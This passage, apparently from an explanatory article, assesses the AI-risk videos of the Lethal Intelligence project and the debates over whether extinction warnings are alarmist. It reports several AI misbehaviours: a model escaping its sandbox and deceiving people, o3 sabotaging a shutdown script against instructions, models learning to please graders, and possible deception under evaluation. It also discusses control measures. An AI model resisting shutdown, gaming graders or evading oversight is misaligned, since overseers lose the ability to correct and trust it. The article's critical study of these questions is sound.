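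More recent message tests suggest a compromise. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Conservative and liberal men and women all responded well to a message that began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, hacked other systems and deceived people, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and a good reaction on a dial may not last. Still, the result fits the findings of both Trippenbach and the Observatory, because people seem able to take in a catastrophe when something familiar leads up to it.

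Zafiris follows that order more closely on *Warning Shots* than in the Guide. On the weekly programme, he often starts with wages or electricity bills and ends with loss of control. It might therefore work better on sceptical newcomers than the Guide, which he made for them, though nobody is known to have tested either.

Some people in Zafiris's circle worry about the emotional harm. Shapira, who half-jokingly calls his approach "fearmongering", debated with the podcaster Eneasz Brodski whether spreading awareness of doom helps humanity or just makes people miserable. None of the surveys above measured misery. A viewer who was frightened by a film, slept badly and took no action would still count towards its viewer-minutes, and might well report a higher probability of extinction.

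Research on fear appeals, most of it about health, generally finds that a frightening message is more persuasive when it comes with an action that people believe will work. A smoker has good reason to believe that quitting will help, but someone frightened by AI has much less reason to think that sending an email or joining a protest will make them safer. The Siliconversations video addressed this about as well as a short video can, by naming one action and showing that it took 17 seconds. Viewers who find Lethal Intelligence through PauseAI also get suggestions, because the group's reading list ends with advice to write letters, join protests or donate. Someone who comes across the Guide in a YouTube feed may be frightened without getting any suggestions about what to do.

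## Is it alarmist, and does it oversimplify?

There is no known substantive published criticism of Lethal Intelligence by name. This is little reason to trust the Guide, because nobody appears to have publicly checked its facts. Critics have focused on better-known videos, on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and on the argument Zafiris shares with them.

A video of this kind can get most of its facts right and still mislead, as a dispute on LessWrong over the "$100B plan" video shows. The 16-minute film about AI risk is narrated in the voice of the actor Stephen Fry. One commenter found surprisingly few errors in the transcript. The only plainly false claim they noticed was that OpenAI had broken a promise not to work with armed forces, when the company had only changed its terms of service. Another commenter thought the makers had set out to persuade, and would not recommend the film to anyone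 who wanted to understand the subject.

This critic objected most to a "70% chance of extinction", which came from two chatbots. In at least one exchange, the user had asked for a blunt, entertaining answer. A newer model put the chance of extinction at 40 to 50 per cent, but when asked to be completely honest and blunt, it gave humanity only a 30 to 40 per cent chance of survival. Viewers can learn almost nothing about extinction from a number that changes this much with the wording of the request, even if the film reports it accurately. A third commenter called the same film the best introduction for lay people they had seen.

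Some of Zafiris's images are open to a similar complaint. The AI Risk Network reports that when he discussed OpenAI's home cameras on *Warning Shots*, he asked listeners to picture "a creature with billions of eyes". The image is memorable, but it presents a company's data collection as a monster and leaves out the company.

### The 30 per cent figure

In episode 40 of *Warning Shots* in May 2026, Zafiris cited a hallucination rate for language models in air traffic control that is specific enough to check. No known published study contains that figure. Wilkins had warned of "severe hallucinations" a few weeks earlier, in *America Trembles as Transportation Secretary Announces Plans for Air Traffic Controllers*, but gave no rate.

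*Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) gives the nearest match, a rate of 15 to 25 per cent for models adapted to a specialist field. That range comes from earlier work and describes answers to technical questions, where a model might invent a regulation, rather than instructions to aircraft.

Researchers have also tested models on real radio traffic. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, gave eleven models 1,000 transcribed messages from the ground-control frequencies at Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to identify what each message required and pick out the details. The score for a message was:

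Score = r × (weight of the critical details identified correctly ÷ weight of all its critical details)

Here r is 1 if the model recognised the type of action. If it did not, r is 0.8 for low-risk actions, 0.4 for medium-risk and 0 for high-risk. Five licensed controllers rated how much each kind of detail mattered, so an aircraft's callsign has a weight of 1 and another vehicle has a weight of 0.65. A model that identified the aircraft that had to give way, but not the vehicle it had to give way to, would score 1 ÷ 1.65, or about 0.61.

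The best model averaged 0.69. Someone could misread the remaining 0.31 as "30 per cent wrong", though nothing shows that Zafiris did. The score is not an error rate because it gives partial credit. When Chang and colleagues required every critical detail to be right, the best model succeeded on only 42 per cent of messages. By that standard, Zafiris's figure understated how often the models failed, although they had no special training for the task.

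A later study, *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), tested nine models in the role of controller. The models often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions, and the study recommends keeping them outside the control loop. Zafiris was therefore right that language models were not reliable enough to direct aircraft, but his number has no known basis.

It also had limited bearing on the news he was discussing. The US government's tool, SMART, is meant to reduce delays by adjusting flight times by a few minutes, up to 45 days in advance. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "hell no" to AI managing the airspace, according to CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. A listener who heard only the 30 per cent figure could easily have thought that a chatbot would be talking to pilots.

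### Would a capable AI seek power?

Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to seek power, but the reason may be too weak to matter. The argument is strongest for a system that pursues one goal over a long time and judges everything by it. An AI that draws up a train timetable and then stops gains little from acquiring more computing power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. They argue that even a very capable system has only as much power as people and institutions let it have, and they think people can keep that power small.

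Defenders of the extinction argument reply that companies are building agents to work on long tasks with little supervision, because customers will pay for that. The longer an agent works towards a goal, the more often interruptions will hinder it.

Experiments on shutdown give this reply some support. In 2025, the research group Palisade gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script, including in 7 of 100 runs where its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined the same set-up and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. They concluded that the model had been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later reported that several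 other models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to.

Nobody had programmed these models to preserve themselves, so the experiments suggest that such behaviour can arise without being built in deliberately. But the Guide's argument depends on AI accumulating money, computers and influence over months, which goes far beyond disabling a script to finish some sums.

### Would its goals go wrong by default?

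Many people who expect AI's goals to go wrong argue that countless goals would produce good behaviour in training, but developers intended only a few of them. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, disputed this reasoning in 2024. They pointed out that countless programs would also fit a neural network's training data and fail on new data, yet trained networks usually handle new data well. They concluded that counting the possibilities is little help in predicting which one training will find.

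Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary use would expose bad goals early. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its makers would withdraw it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This argument works well against the old story of an AI that takes its orders too literally, but less well against the concern that an AI might behave well because it knows it is being assessed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models can deceive, but treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on during testing and use.

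Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), in which researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader favored.

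This makes good test results less reassuring, since a model that has learned to please graders will tend to do well on whatever they check. However, the run included no safety training, which companies normally add. The experiment therefore supports Zafiris if "by default" means what happens when developers do nothing to prevent it, but leaves the matter open if it means what happens when they make a normal effort. The model's tendency to seek good marks also does not yet amount to a goal that requires anyone's death.

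### Could people regain control?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think safety depends on giving an AI the right goals, because operators can monitor a system, limit its permissions, audit its decisions and install circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. They also expect hospitals, airlines and other safety-critical organisations to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes have serious consequences and regulators intervene.

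Zafiris replies that people will give these protections away, and two events from 2026 partly support him. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to about forty companies, but members of a Discord group guessed its web address and used it for weeks, according to The AI Risk Network. In October, members of Congress complained that the government was introducing SMART around Washington although they had seen no safety tests. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that some safety workers had received only days' notice and others none. Narayanan and Kapoor expected institutions like the government to be careful.

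In both cases people made the mistakes and could still correct them, by changing an address or withdrawing the software. Neither involved an AI resisting human control. The extinction argument requires a mistake that nobody can correct, perhaps because the system has copied itself elsewhere or because society has come to depend on it. Today's incidents can reveal careless safeguards, but they can't show whether good ones would hold against an opponent that plans better than the safeguards' designers.

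### From "this can happen" to "this will kill everyone"

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, objects that there are too many contingencies between Yudkowsky and Soares's premises and their conclusion that everyone will die.

Reaching the strong claim through the three steps above requires high confidence in each one. If someone gives each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 73 per cent, still slightly below Sherman's P(doom). Even if all three happen, people have lost control but have not necessarily died, so a presenter who moves from "existential risk" to "everyone dies" without explanation has skipped a step. Other routes to disaster, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon, would add to the total risk.

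Experts differ enormously on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent on one wording and 10 per cent on another. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist in AI risk gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, has dismissed the idea as nonsense, and Yudkowsky is at the opposite extreme.

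The surveys predate the rapid progress of 2026, and no survey as large has measured how opinion has changed since. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most AI experts saw no scientific support for an imminent danger to the species. That is compatible with the survey, because a researcher can put the risk at 5 per cent and think the danger would come much later. A film would be fair to this evidence if it told viewers that many experts take the risk of extinction seriously, but alarmist if it said that experts expect extinction.

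### Distraction and violence

Critics often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

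That is good evidence against the charge as it applies to individual viewers. It is weaker evidence about newspapers or parliaments, where time spent on one subject does leave less for others. The complaint also fits Zafiris poorly, since many of his comments on *Warning Shots* are about wages, electricity and local government.

The worry about violence is more serious. In April 2026, a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco and allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune (2026) reports that the authorities found a manifesto that warned of extinction from AI and threatened murder. The report does not link the man to Lethal Intelligence.

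Critics fear that someone who believes a few engineers are about to kill everyone may come to see violence as self-defence. Campaigners can answer that any warning about a grave danger might reach an unstable person, and that keeping quiet would be worse if the danger is real. One alleged crime can't show that such warnings make violence more common. Fortune also describes a shooting at the home of an Indiana councilman who had backed a data centre, so hostility towards AI projects may have causes other than fear of extinction. Still, because warnings might lead to violence, presenters have reason to be careful with words like "murder" and to suggest something lawful that a frightened viewer can do.

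Sherman's language is much harsher than anything on record from Zafiris. When he became the Center for AI Safety's director of public engagement in 2025, he said that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". The center's press release, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, promised video ads, new podcasts and partnerships with influencers, with Sherman as national spokesperson. A mainstream nonprofit was therefore willing to be publicly associated with very blunt language.

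No reliable report explains how or when the job ended. The forum user dirk and others discussed Shapira's social media post about it, but that is not enough evidence to say why someone left. The Center for AI Safety (2026) announced in June 2026 that Rochelle Nadhiri, a former Robinhood and Meta executive, would be its head of public engagement.

### Hype, and the warnings from inside

Some critics suspect that doom-focused media help the companies they attack. After watching Hank Green interview Soares, the blogger at fromjason.xyz complained that Soares's message was impossible to distinguish from the technology industry's lobbying. The suspicion has some logic, because anyone who says a product could end the world is also saying it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. Fear might also lead governments to write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

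This criticism describes Zafiris's motives poorly. He supports obstacles to new data centres and argues that Anthropic's valuation pushes the company to neglect safety. His videos could still unintentionally add to the industry's mystique, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

Warnings from company staff in 2026 are harder to explain as marketing. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. The researcher had spent several years at OpenAI, where he helped train some of its most advanced models, and had moved to Anthropic only months earlier because of its reputation for safety. In a television interview carried by OPB, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said the researcher had concluded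 that no company could build AI safely while competing with its rivals and with China, and wanted the government to step in.

A month later, three people whom OpenAI had fired said the company had punished them for speaking up about safety. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dispute is about how the company treats critics and provides little evidence about extinction.

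The resignation bears more directly on the charge of alarmism, because it shows that people who train these systems also fear extinction. That makes the fear difficult to dismiss as something YouTubers invented. These people may know about unreleased models that outsiders can't examine, though working in a laboratory doesn't make anyone good at forecasting human extinction. The researcher put the chance that AI would end humanity at roughly 10 per cent. Most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, but he evidently thinks humanity is much more likely to survive than not, and a film that cited him as proof that everyone will die would be misusing his warning.
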